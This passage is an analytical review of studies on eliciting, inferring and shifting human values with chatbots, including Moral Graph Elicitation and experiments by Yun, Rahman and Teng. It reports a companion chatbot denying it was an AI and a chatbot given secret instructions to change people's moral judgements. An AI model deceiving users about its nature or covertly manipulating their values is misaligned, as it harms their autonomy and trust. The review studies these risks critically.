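
The researchers hope that following links will bring the values of experienced people to the top without anyone having to choose the experts. They used a prompt to find 60 conversations in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22 per cent of these conversations. As votes accumulated, it rose to the top of the PageRank list but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This result is encouraging but covers only one value on one question. The other 47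 or so conversations produced 19 different values, and the paper does not trace how their rankings changed.

To use the graph, a model would identify the context at each point in a conversation, look up the highest-ranking value for that context, and answer in line with that value. The researchers demonstrated this by prompting GPT-4 while one of them played a parent whose child refuses to take Ritalin. They left training a model for later. They acknowledged that the best value for a person in some situations, such as therapy, may not be the best one for an AI system.

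### What the trial found

| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Participants who reached a values card | 97% |
| Felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
| Felt well represented by their card after merging of duplicates | 95% |
| Thought their value had a fair position in the graph | 89% |
| Said the process clarified their thinking | 71% |
| Gained respect for other participants | 75% |
| Median time to complete the process | 15 minutes |
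| Values in the final graph | 85 |
| Links in the final graph | 100 |

The chatbot reached a card with 97 per cent of people in 15 minutes, which is an achievement, particularly as some of them began with slogans. The process is short enough to use with thousands of people, and participants wrote enthusiastic comments about it. It also produced a mostly consistent graph, with only one small loop in the votes.

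Each link has less support than a sample of 500 people might suggest. If every participant voted on three stories, there were 1,500 votes, or an average of at most 15 for each of the 100 links. The 2023 report counted only 71 possible links with enough votes to consider, and the researchers dropped two of them because voters disagreed about the direction. The 2024 paper does not explain how the number of links rose to 100.

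Researchers have also described the 89 per cent figure in several ways. It comes from a question that showed participants their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and asked whether its position was fair. The paper's abstract says that they thought the final graph was fair, though this question showed them only three of its 85 values. An appendix says that 89 per cent of those with a "less wise" value endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, which is a much stronger claim, since a person can think her value was ranked fairly and still prefer it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later proposal for aligning AI systems and institutions together, says that 89 per cent found both the process and the output fair.

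For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues had two groups of 300 people use Pol.is, the website that Collective Constitutional AI had used to collect statements and votes. The interviewed group gave higher ratings on every relevant question, including whether the values they submitted expressed what they cared about. People therefore seem to prefer a conversation to a list of other people's statements. But participants were rating their own experience, and a polite chatbot has an advantage in such ratings even if it records their values incorrectly.

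The researchers also showed participants cards from all three questions and asked which ones it would be wise to apply to the question they had chosen. Participants picked 38.2 per cent of the cards from their own question and 38.3 per cent of those from the others. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values carry over to new situations. But a card that suits questions about both an abortion and a riot may be rather vague, which would count against their claim that the cards give detailed guidance. The software had also selected cards that resembled the participant's own value, which made participants more likely to pick the ones from other questions.

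### One model in almost every role

GPT-4 conducted the interviews and wrote the cards and stories. Prompted language models also determined whether two cards expressed the same value, named the contexts, rated how ideological people's first answers were, and identified participants with experience of abortion. In MI research, by contrast, someone other than the counsellor usually codes the session, because counsellors are poor judges of their own neutrality.

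If GPT-4 was biased toward gentle advice that respects the user's autonomy, that bias could have shaped the interview, the card and the story, and then looked like agreement among Americans. The successful values do sound like a chatbot's advice. "Igniting Curiosity" beat "Inspiring Discipline", and the most successful value in the religious part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasizes the individual's own conscience. Many Americans may hold these values anyway, so the resemblance is a reason to investigate the bias but doesn't establish it.

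Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway participants, and they suggest using real stories from people's conversations instead. But the same concern applies to the interviews, because questions can also persuade. For example, the prompt in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) instructs a supposedly neutral chatbot to shift people's moral ratings by asking questions and drawing comparisons.

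Researchers could easily test the stories' influence by reversing them. A reversed story might follow a narrator who drifts from one enthusiasm to another, finishes nothing, and finally learns from a patient teacher that a routine lets her pursue what she loves. If one group read this story, another read the astronomy story, and both thought the narrator had become wiser, the votes would reflect the storytelling more than the values. A third group could vote on the two cards without a story, to show how much the stories add.

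A clinical researcher would look for several other checks that the paper does not report:

- **Repeat interviews.** Nobody was interviewed again a week later to see if they produced the same card. With 85 cards to choose from, even a match in half the cases would be impressive.
- **A second interviewer.** Participants all talked to GPT-4, so nobody could compare interviewers, as Waskow's design allows.
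- **Fidelity coding.** Nobody counted how often the chatbot checked properly for instrumental criteria, or how many items on the cards came from the participants. The published interview would have scored badly on both.
- **A group without an interview.** Nobody wrote their own card on a blank form, for comparison with the cards from the interviews.

These omissions are understandable in a first trial meant mainly to test whether the process worked at all. But they mean we know less about how reliable a values card is than we do about the Valued Living Questionnaire.

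### What it means to endorse a card

Some of the 89.1 per cent who felt well represented may only have been agreeing with a flattering summary. This doubt is stronger for the 95 per cent who felt well represented by their merged card. When a new card seemed to match an existing one, the software showed the participant the existing card, which GPT-4 had written after interviewing someone else. About 485 people reached a card, and the final graph has 85 cards. If each person contributed one value, roughly 400 of them ended up with a card first written for another participant.

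Klingefjord and colleagues take the high approval of these cards as a sign that people share values. They may be right, since 500 Americans are unlikely to hold 500 different values about three questions. But the result also shows that people will endorse a description that does not come from their own interview. The study did not test whether people would also approve of a random card from the same question. If 90 per cent felt well represented by the random card, the 95 per cent would mean very little, but if only 30 per cent did, it would be good evidence that participants can tell their own values from others'.

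The researchers have several replies to the charge that participants were only being agreeable. One is that values cards are hard to fake, because only someone who regularly lives by a value knows what a person living by it pays attention to. This is plausible when people have to list those things themselves, but less plausible when GPT-4 writes the list and they only have to approve it, because it is easier to approve a good description than to write one.

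Another reply is that participants who began with ideological answers felt as well represented as everyone else. They would probably have resented a chatbot that was trying to convert them. This is decent evidence against crude conversion, but it would not reveal smaller changes, such as an added feeling or a missing condition, which a participant may not notice or may give up trying to correct.

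The Meaning Alignment Institute also reported that people thought the cards represented what they cared about better than their own first answers did. That could easily be true, since a first answer may be a hastily typed slogan. But a card can also sound better than a person's own answer because it is fluently written, without being more accurate.

Edelman and colleagues, who include everyone who wrote the 2024 study, discuss the problem themselves. They criticize methods that record values as unstructured text, because a user's satisfaction may then reflect successful elicitation "or subtle manipulation, with no clear way to tell the difference". They expect a structured format to help by filtering out slogans, fashions and social pressure. It may, but the format controls what kind of content can go on a card, not whose idea it was. The "Religious Adherence" card, for example, fits the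 format, down to the feelings of loyalty and blessing. Their paper also lists as an open question how to tell whether an AI system is giving people genuine moral assistance or subtly manipulating them.

*Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) tested accuracy by prediction instead of endorsement. Participants played a game about privacy, and a few days later they answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code outside a café to get half off their next purchase. The researchers compared these answers with predictions a GPT model had made from the game results. Flattering the participant doesn't improve a profile's score on this kind of test. But a model might predict many of the answers just by knowing that most people like discounts, so its predictions should also have to be more accurate than those it would make for an average person.

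A similar test would suit values cards. GPT-4 could write two replies to the girl considering an abortion, one following the participant's card and one following somebody else's. The participant would choose the reply that better expressed what they had meant, without knowing which card each reply followed. In 2023 the institute described a similar plan to generate replies from the cards and check them with users. It also warned that participants had judged only the process, and that their satisfaction would probably fall once a model acted on the graph in ways some of them disliked.

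### Later work and the lack of a replication

The institute next planned to build a larger graph, with 100 questions instead of three and participants from around the world. It estimated that recruiting the participants and running the interviews would cost $50,000. It would then train a version of ChatGPT on the graph and see whether people preferred that version.

The plan then shifted to synthetic data. Klingefjord's *Wise AI*, a funding page for the next stage, proposed generating it, and the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications*, an undated list of projects, describes a "large-scale synthetic moral graph". The institute then produced *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B trained on artificial conversations in which a chain of prompts had worked out what to pay attention to. The model marks the parts of its answers that draw on a particular value, so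 users can see which considerations are supposed to be guiding it. No paper accompanies the model, and its training data did not come from the 500 participants. Generating synthetic values is much cheaper than interviewing people, but there is no interviewee to confirm that a synthetic value is their own, and the case for the moral graph had rested largely on people recognizing their own values.

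Since then the Meaning Alignment Institute has written mostly about other subjects. Its list of posts up to February 2026 includes proposals for AI systems that would bargain with companies on consumers' behalf, but no second trial of the moral graph with human participants. In the most recent post, *Model Integrity and Character*, the institute compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's written guidance for their models and prefers Anthropic's description of a character to OpenAI's list of rules. *Choice Vectors* (Watson et al., 2025) proposes a "moral graph" for adapting a model to one person but does not repeat the interviews.

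No independent group appears to have replicated the 2023 trial. Edelman and colleagues still cite its 89 per cent figure, and they ask whether the method can work for larger and more diverse populations. Newer models have replaced GPT-4, so a replication today would probably use a different interviewer. Asking a similar sample the same three questions could begin to show how many of the 85 values depended on GPT-4 as the interviewer.

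## Inferring a person's values from a month of chat

An interviewer who asks people what they value may steer their answers. A language model could instead infer their values from ordinary conversation. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tried this with 20 people, who chatted with a companion bot called Day for about a month in the summer of 2025. In a long interview afterwards, the participants judged the description of their values that a model had produced from the chats.

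Schwartz's theory gives some reason to expect that a model can infer values from chat, because it holds that values motivate what people do and affect how they feel. Someone who complains about a boring job or enjoys a weekend with friends may reveal a value without naming it. The participants were in their twenties and came from the researchers' own networks, though they represented 15 cultural backgrounds. On average, they sent 159 messages to the chatbot, Day, and spent 3.3 hours talking to it. They also completed the PVQ-RR, so the researchers had a record of their values to compare with the model's.

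### How Day got people talking

Anthropic's May 2025 model, Claude Sonnet 4, generated Day's messages. Its basic prompt told it to chat casually with a good friend and did not mention values. Yun and colleagues conclude that values emerged without targeted questions.

Day was not told to ask people about their values, but its questions sometimes followed a plan written by a model instructed to identify them. Before each session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the person's earlier chats and wrote a profile and a set of goals, which went into Day's prompt. For part of the study, Gemini was instructed to work out the person's "core motivations, fears, values" and find topics worth exploring in more depth. For the rest, it looked for parts of the person's life that the chats had not yet covered.

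Day also offered interpretations. It told one woman that she had spent her whole life being everyone's emotional support and had probably never learned to celebrate her own successes, and asked if this was why she feared hearing what her partner saw in her. An MI counsellor might make a similar guess, but would watch for her to correct it. If the woman agreed just to keep the conversation going, a model later given the transcript could treat Day's interpretation as evidence about her.

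### A map of topics and four imitations

In the first test, Gemini made a map of the topics each person had discussed, about 110 per person. It grouped them under six areas of life, such as work and leisure, and rated how positively the person had talked about them. Participants could click on a topic to see the messages behind it and the model's reasoning.

Eighteen of the 20 participants agreed that the map was accurate. But entries such as "cheap chicken recipes" and "Taylor Swift obsession" are topics rather than values, so their agreement shows mainly that the map reflected what they had talked about. One participant pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the model's picture of her would be based on her job, which was only part of her life.

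In the second test, a faster model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered five questions as if it were the participant. Two questions, the same for everyone, were about the responsibilities of the wealthy and the choice between community and individual freedom. The participant had written the other three as questions for a possible new friend, such as "What makes you laugh?"

Each question came with four unlabelled answers in random order. Gemini based one on the chats and another only on the participant's 19 PVQ-RR scores. It wrote the third to express the opposite of the views it had inferred from the chats, and based the fourth on a random set of value scores. Participants rated each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

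| Basis of the answer | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| PVQ-RR scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite of the chats | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

The random and opposite answers make this a better test than asking people whether they endorse a single description, as the trial of Moral Graph Elicitation did. Participants clearly did not accept whatever the model wrote. But the opposite answers were an easy comparison, and several people spotted them at once. The random answers are more informative because they contained nothing about the participant, yet they scored close to the middle of the scale. Some people said they gave these answers middling marks for being nice or general. Information about the participant therefore raised scores by a little over a point.

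Participants rated answers based on a month of chat only slightly higher than answers based on 19 numbers from a questionnaire. That advantage may have come from style, because the chat-based answers imitated the participant's way of writing and a single rating covered both style and content. One woman, who had asked about Myers–Briggs personality types, gave the chat-based answer 6 out of 6 even though it assigned her an introverted type and she is an extrovert. She thought the mistake was fair because Day had interacted with her only in a chatroom.

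### The predicted questionnaires

For the third test, Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in the PVQ-RR as each participant and gave a reason for every answer. The researchers charted the 19 values from the participant's answers and from the model's, and participants compared charts in pairs without knowing where they came from. In two of the pairs, one chart was the mirror image of the other, so a value 2 points above the person's average in one was 2 points below it in the other. In the final pair, 15 participants preferred the chart of their own answers and 5 preferred the chart of the model's.

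The model matched the participant's answer exactly 30 per cent of the time and came within one point 64 per cent of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random guesses on a six-point scale would come within one point between a third and half of the time, depending on how people answered. A program that always answered 4 would be within one point of everyone who chose 3, 4 or 5. The paper does not report how well such guesses would have done.

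The participants' and the model's scores for the 19 values had a rank correlation of about 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A generic profile might also do fairly well on this measure. If most people in their twenties care more about their friends than about telling others what to do, a model could get much of the ranking right without reading any chats.

Agreement varied widely from value to value. The table gives some of the best and worst results. Weighted kappa is a version of kappa that counts larger disagreements more heavily.

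| Value | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
| Caring for those close to one | 76% | 0.33 |
| Tradition | 54% | 0.15 |
| Power through wealth | 49% | 0.11 |
| Security of society | 54% | 0.08 |
| Public image | 51% | 0.07 |
| Independence of thought | 75% | 0.01 |

The model's ratings for independence of thought were usually within a point of the participants' own, but its kappa was almost zero. Probably both the model and the participants gave high ratings nearly every time, so the errors were small but the model's ratings didn't show who valued independence more. Its humility ratings were off by more than a point more often, but they distinguished between people much better. The percentages fit 63 answers per value, which would mean 21 people instead of 20, though one extra person would make little difference.

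The model also systematically overestimated self-direction (independence of thought and action) and underestimated tradition and power. Yun and colleagues think it probably picked up this leaning from its training data. *Growth First, Care Second* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides some support, finding that language models consistently put exploration and growth ahead of benevolence and connection in everyday dilemmas. But that study concerned the models' own priorities, and a model that strongly prefers growth might still recognise that a person is traditional.

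Another explanation is that tradition seldom came up. Only 6 per cent of the topics on the maps fell under culture, the smallest of the six areas. Suppose Ray, the invented smoker, told Day about his shifts and his daughter's football but never mentioned driving his mother to church. The model might rate tradition low for him only because his chats contained nothing about it. Researchers could compare these explanations by checking whether the error shrinks for people who did talk about religion or family customs. The chatting itself may also have contributed, since *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that brief conversations with language models temporarily shifted people's reported values towards openness to change, which includes self-direction.

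The model's answers were at least as consistent as the participants', with a median Cronbach's alpha of 0.78 compared with 0.72. Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, though. For security of society, the model's alpha was 0.79 even though its answers barely agreed with the participants'. If the chats contain nothing about national security, a model can still be perfectly consistent by giving all three portraits a low rating.

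### Why thirteen people were convinced

By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, and 7 agreed that it can have them. Only 5 people chose the model's chart, so at least 8 of the 13 must have preferred their own questionnaire to the model's. These views are compatible, since a person may feel that a friend understands them even if the friend couldn't fill in a questionnaire for them.

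However, the explanations may have impressed people more than the predictions did. One man rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, as the model had predicted. The model's explanation drew on his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school, and he marvelled at "how precise they got it". Connecting the rating to his hobbies and career made the prediction seem insightful, though one matching answer out of 57 is unremarkable on its own.

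Yun and colleagues say that they studied how people perceive the model's understanding, and that a persuasive explanation may sway people whether or not it is faithful. The 13 are therefore weak evidence that the model understood anyone, and better evidence that a moderately accurate profile, with reasons drawn from a person's own life, can win that person's confidence.

### When the model and the participant disagreed

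Participants often rejected the model's answer. One had rated being wealthy 5 out of 6, while the model gave it 2 and cited a cheap kebab he had eaten for lunch. He thought this "super forced". Another expected the model to infer from his talk of meditation that he cared about nature, and was surprised when it didn't. A woman had described herself as embarrassed to exist, and the model mistook this feeling for a value, inferring that avoiding shame mattered greatly to her. She gave it only 3 out of 6 and said she didn't really care what other people thought of her.

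Other participants decided that the mistake was theirs. Two realised they had misread some questions. A Korean participant said people from her country tend to choose answers in the middle, and that she might be more opinionated if she took the questionnaire again. These corrections are reasonable because a participant can reread the question and check her answer against it.

A PhD student's case is more troubling. He had rated the security of his country 5, but the model rated it 2 and gave the reason "not really something I think about", although the subject had never come up in the chats. When he read this explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true." Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily. People seldom think about the security of a country that seems safe, but they may still care about it very much.

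A historian gave caring for nature a 5, and the model gave it a 2. She came to think the model's score was fair, because she cared about nature a lot but wasn't doing much for it. The PVQ-RR does not measure conduct, though, so her original answer may have been right.

The paper describes these cases without counting them, so we don't know how often people deferred. The interviews also can't show whether a person who changed her mind had discovered something about her values or been persuaded by the model's explanation. Researchers could test this by having the model write equally fluent reasons for random scores and checking whether people accept those scores as often as its real predictions. They could also ask people to complete the questionnaire again a month later, without the explanation in front of them.

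### "Weaponized empathy" and consent

Yun and colleagues warn that companies could exploit this trust through "weaponized empathy", responses that sound caring but serve to steer people or extract information from them. A chatbot that correctly understood how much Ray wanted to be a good father could still act against his interests, for example by using his daughter to sell him something he didn't need.

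They argue that such a chatbot would be harder to resist than a manipulative person. People have some sense of what other people want and can watch their faces for signs of deceit, but they cannot see what a company trained its model to achieve. The chatbot also has no reputation or friendship to lose. The contrast is a little overdrawn, since human fraudsters also deceive people by letter and email, without showing their faces. The study also did not test the danger, because nobody used a profile to persuade a participant. But participants readily trusted the explanations, which makes the warning plausible.

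Day came closer to this than the researchers acknowledge. They write that their study had no hidden objectives, but *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), a companion study of the same chats, reports that participants did not know about Day's questioning strategies until the interview. The consent form had stated that they would talk to an AI that mimicked human behaviour and that researchers might analyse the logs. Even so, when one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day replied that it wasn't an AI. An ethics committee approved the study, and the researchers explained everything afterwards, which a company might not do.

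Seventy per cent of participants said that seeing their conversations analysed did not make them uneasy, but 85 per cent worried about companies building profiles of people's values. One woman said that Day had seemed like a person but was taking notes "in the background".

A participant's consent also does not cover the people they mention. Anyone who chats for a month will mention relatives and friends. One participant discussed her mother's politics, and another described his roommate's habits. Yun and colleagues want systems that let users see what the model has inferred, including about others, and limit or withdraw it. Users could then protect themselves, but the people they mention would still have no say.

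### Ordinary talk or an interview

Inference avoids some of the faults of the interviews in Moral Graph Elicitation. Instead of fifteen minutes of questions about people's values, the model could use remarks they had made for their own reasons, over several weeks and in different moods. People also had less opportunity to prepare a flattering answer.

But participants knew that someone might read the chats, because the researchers had told them to talk as if they were in a coffee shop, where anybody could overhear. In the companion study, which included most of the same people, 8 of the 22 participants deliberately limited what they disclosed, while 4 found it easier to confide in an AI. A value that people would discuss only in private may therefore be missing from one person's record and prominent in another's.

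An interviewer can ask about such gaps, and the person can object to what the interviewer writes down. A participant who disliked her values card could say so, even if GPT-4 ignored her objection. If a system infers a person's values from a chat about her weekend without showing them to her, she has nothing to object to until it acts on them.

A model could combine the two methods by reading the chats first, then asking directly about the values for which it had found little evidence. It would need to ask before showing the person its guesses, since several participants changed their minds after reading them. For example, it could ask Ray whether religion or family customs mattered to him, instead of giving tradition a 2.

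## Whether a neutral chatbot conversation changes the values people report

A developer who doesn't want a chatbot to steer people can instruct it not to take sides. *Deflecting the Value Compass*, a preregistered experiment from September 2026 by Hasibur Rahman, Malak Sadek and Smit Desai, tested whether this is enough. Some participants discussed a dilemma with a chatbot that was not allowed to recommend a decision or promote any value, while others only read about the dilemma. Those who had talked to the chatbot gave more weight to personal success afterwards, but the difference had disappeared by the next task.

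### Advice for three strangers

The researchers recruited 200 US adults through Prolific and told them the study was about giving advice and assessing language models. Participants advised three people who had posted real dilemmas on Reddit. The first could move to another city for a better-paid, more senior job, but had a partner who liked where they lived. The second, aged 18, had a sports scholarship and hoped to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. The third, aged 23, had signed a lease two hours away, but he paid half his family's rent and did most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability.

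In each of three phases, participants read a different dilemma, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and then rated 19 of the PVQ-RR's 57 portraits, one for each value. Nobody used AI in the first or third phase. In the second, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash (50 with each) before writing their advice. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it instead.

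All three models had the same prompt. It told them to act as a "thinking partner" who helps the reader reason, and it named no values. Each conversation began with the same message from the participant, asking for the main things to weigh. Participants then typed whatever they liked and could move on after five messages or ten minutes.

Rahman and colleagues split the questionnaire into three parts, so nobody saw the same portrait twice, but the parts were not quite equivalent. When 100 other people completed all three, their average scores on some groups of values differed between parts by up to 0.37 points, about the size of the effect the researchers later found. To deal with this, the researchers rotated the order of the parts and adjusted for it in their analysis. That works for averages over 50 people, but it would not make one person's scores before and after an interview comparable.

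### Talking compared with reading

The control group also read AI-written text, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of just reading such text. It appeared in the same window and under the same "thinking partner" label as the chats, but participants could not reply to it. The researchers made it by merging the three models' accounts of each dilemma into about 350 words.

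The two groups still differed in more than the chance to reply. People who chatted spent about 3.7 minutes longer on the second phase and had to put their thoughts into words before writing their advice. The fixed text only restated considerations already in the post, whereas a live model could introduce new ones. The experiment can therefore show the effect of the conversation as a whole, including the extra time and any new ideas, but it can't show that the exchange of messages caused that effect.

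### A shift towards personal success

Schwartz combines his values into four larger groups. Openness to change covers independence, stimulation and pleasure, and self-enhancement covers achievement and both kinds of power. These have a personal focus. Conservation, which includes security and tradition, and self-transcendence, which includes caring and justice, have a social focus. The main outcome compares the two sides:

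Personal focus = average rating of 7 personal portraits − average rating of 10 social portraits

The score leaves out the portraits of public image and humility. If Ray, the invented smoker, gives the personal portraits an average of 3.7 and the social ones 4.1, his score is −0.4, close to where the participants began. Centring his ratings would not change this score, because it would subtract the same amount from both averages.

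After the conversations, personal focus had risen more among those who chatted than among those who read:

| Chatbot | Extra rise in personal focus | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 points | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 points | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.31 points | 0.37 |

Ray's score would rise by 0.43 if he gave three of the seven personal portraits one more point and changed nothing else. The effect size is the shift divided by the standard deviation of the starting scores, which was 0.84. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who chatted would have a higher personal focus than a randomly chosen reader about 60 to 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ. The average shift is therefore clear, but many people who chatted were still more socially focused than many who read.

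Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group. Participants identified more with portraits of ambitious or powerful people than before, while their ratings of portraits of caring people did not fall much. The centred score for concern for others fell mainly because participants' ratings rose overall.

### How completely it faded

In the third phase, which took most people about six minutes, the differences between those who had chatted and those who had read ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 points, and none was significant. With only 50 people in each group, a small effect could have remained undetected, but most of the original effect was clearly gone.

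Participants had still not fully returned to where they started. The gap narrowed between the second and third phases, but about a third of that narrowing came from the readers, who had been drifting towards personal focus throughout the session. On a measure that combines all four groups of values, people who had chatted were still 0.22 to 0.24 points from where they started, down from 0.36 to 0.41 straight after the chat. The readers were 0.17 points from where they started. Repeatedly weighing a stranger's plans against the needs of his family may shift people's values a little even without a chatbot.

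One difference appeared only in the third phase. People who had chatted had become more alike than the readers in how strongly they favoured some values over others, though not in which values they favoured. This was partly because the readers had become less alike. Nobody had predicted this delayed effect, so it needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

### What participants noticed, and what they wrote

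After the second phase, participants rated the AI on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness. Among those who chatted, these ratings together explained 7.5 per cent of the variation in how far their values shifted, which was not statistically significant. A satisfaction survey at the end of an interview would therefore not have revealed the chatbot's influence.

The conversations also affected the wording of participants' advice. Rahman and colleagues compared each piece of advice with the chatbot's messages to that participant, and with its messages to someone else who had discussed the same dilemma with the same model. The share of the advice's content words that also appeared in the chatbot's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the participant's own conversation. Participants were not copying, since the longest run of shared words averaged fewer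 than two. Their advice did not become more similar to each other's, because each person drew on a different conversation.

It is less certain that the words came from the chatbot. If Ray asked about the younger sibling, the model would talk about the sibling, and Ray would probably mention the sibling in his advice whatever the model had said. The comparison attributes all of this overlap to the chatbot, though some of the ideas may have been Ray's. People whose advice borrowed more from the chatbot did not shift their values more. The researchers did not score which side the advice favoured, so we don't know whether the change in values altered what anyone recommended.

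### Why a neutral conversation might have this effect

The models may have given more attention to personal considerations than to social ones. Their prompt prohibited recommendations but did not require them to spend as long on the partner as on the promotion. Rogers's selective responses suggest that a counsellor practising equipoise would have to watch for the same imbalance. The researchers do not report how often each model raised each kind of consideration, though anyone with the transcripts could count.

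They suspect a cultural bias. Language models tend to give answers typical of Western, educated and wealthy populations, which put relatively more weight on autonomy and achievement. This bias could explain why models from three companies moved people in the same direction. The explanation would fit better if the rise in self-enhancement came from achievement rather than power, but Rahman and colleagues did not analyse the 19 values separately. A general bias towards independence, which Yun and colleagues suspected in Gemini, would not by itself explain a rise in self-enhancement.

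An earlier experiment shows that a chatbot's choice of emphasis alone can change people's preferences. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans talked about defence spending with one of three chatbots running on GPT-4-turbo in 2024. All three had the same accurate facts. One stressed what the money could do for education and health care, another framed the facts in favour of higher spending, and the third was neutral. Compared with people who talked to the neutral chatbot, those who talked to the first preferred less defence spending and those who talked to the second preferred more.

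About a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases. Some of those who resisted hardened their original view. The result is less secure than the sample size suggests, because the analysis left out 178 of the 514 people recruited, mostly for reasons such as dropping out or sending too few messages. Wise and colleagues designed the emphasis to persuade, so they show that selective emphasis can work, but not that Rahman's chatbots used it.

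Temporary accessibility explains the timing better. Ideas that a person has just used come to mind easily for a while, until other things replace them. A participant who has spent ten minutes discussing a promotion may recognise himself more readily in a portrait of an ambitious person, and less readily once he has moved on to somebody else's problem. The readers encountered the same basic ideas, so exposure alone cannot explain the difference between the groups, but longer and more active thinking might. To test this, researchers could have some readers spend four more minutes writing notes on the dilemma. If their values shifted as much as those of the chatbot group, a chatbot would not be necessary to produce the shift. But accessibility doesn't explain why the shift went towards personal success, since every dilemma also involved a partner or a family.

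The dilemmas may have determined which way people's reported values shifted. All three posters wanted something for themselves and worried about what it would do to others. A chatbot helping somebody think about such a post might ask what the poster wants, because the poster has already explained their duty to others at length. This is a guess, but it could be tested with different dilemmas. If the posters had already decided to please themselves and barely mentioned their families, the same chatbots might have moved people towards social values. A dilemma between safety and adventure might have moved them in another direction.

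These explanations can all be partly true. The dilemma could supply the ideas, the model could emphasize some of them, and the conversation could keep them in people's minds until they answer the questionnaire. The experiment supports the claim that talking about this kind of dilemma makes people temporarily report more interest in success, but not the broader claim that chatbots make people selfish.

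### When the chatbot is trying to change people's minds

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Yue Teng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, suggests that deliberate influence by a chatbot can last much longer than a few minutes. Fifty-three participants judged eight events, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly, on a scale from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each judgement, they talked for five minutes with a chatbot running on ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro and then judged the event again. Most of them judged the events a third time about two weeks later.

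For four of the events, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the rating. If the participant had answered above 5, it tried to make them more lenient, and if below 5, stricter. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. The average ratings were:

| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot aimed for a stricter judgement (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
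| Chatbot aimed for a more lenient judgement (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Participants' ratings rose or fell in the direction the chatbot pushed them. But the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, so regression to the mean could be mistaken for persuasion. The average rating stayed flat after unrelated chats, but that does not rule out regression to the mean, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones would cancel out.

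Teng and colleagues therefore split the events that had unrelated chats into those rated high and those rated low. Neither group's ratings changed straight after the chat, so the evidence for an immediate effect of persuasion is convincing. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings fell significantly without any persuasion, so some of the lasting change in the lenient condition would probably have happened anyway. They checked for regression between the second and third ratings but did not report the change from the first rating to the third, which would be the most useful comparison. The effect plausibly persisted, though the claim that it grew stronger is doubtful.

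The unrelated chats in Teng and colleagues' control group had no effect. This need not contradict Rahman's result, because a conversation about dogs is neutral in a different sense from a balanced conversation about the manager and his relative. Teng and colleagues did not test a balanced conversation, so their control group gives an elicitor little evidence about whether an even-handed interview is safe.

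The two experiments also measured different things, so it is hard to compare how long their effects lasted. Teng's participants judged the same events each time, and some may have remembered their last answer and repeated it. Rahman's participants faced a new dilemma and new portraits in the third phase. Influence may well last longer when the aim is to persuade, but it might also last longer when people remember answering the same question. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people about the original dilemma again two weeks after a neutral conversation.

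Participants in Hong Kong found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. Teng and colleagues infer that people were unaware of the influence, but do not report asking them directly, and people can notice an attempt to persuade them without liking the speaker any less. Still, as in Rahman's experiment, people's opinions of the chatbot did not indicate how it had influenced them.

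### Earlier attempts to change values

Psychologists were changing people's reported values before they used chatbots. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, reviewed 25 experiments from 14 articles. They distinguish temporary change, in which something brings a value to mind and makes it seem more important for a while, from long-term change, in which people reorganise how they think about the value. Repeated experiences are more likely to produce long-term change.

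Small cues can immediately change the values people report. In one experiment, participants familiar with both Western and Chinese culture looked at ten pictures. Western pictures raised their ratings of values with a personal focus (d = 0.40), and Chinese pictures raised their ratings of values with a social focus (d = 0.43). The first effect is about the size of the one Rahman and colleagues found, which suggests that a shift of this size can occur without argument or conversation. However, effect sizes from such different designs are only roughly comparable, and the review covered only published experiments, which may overstate how easily values change.

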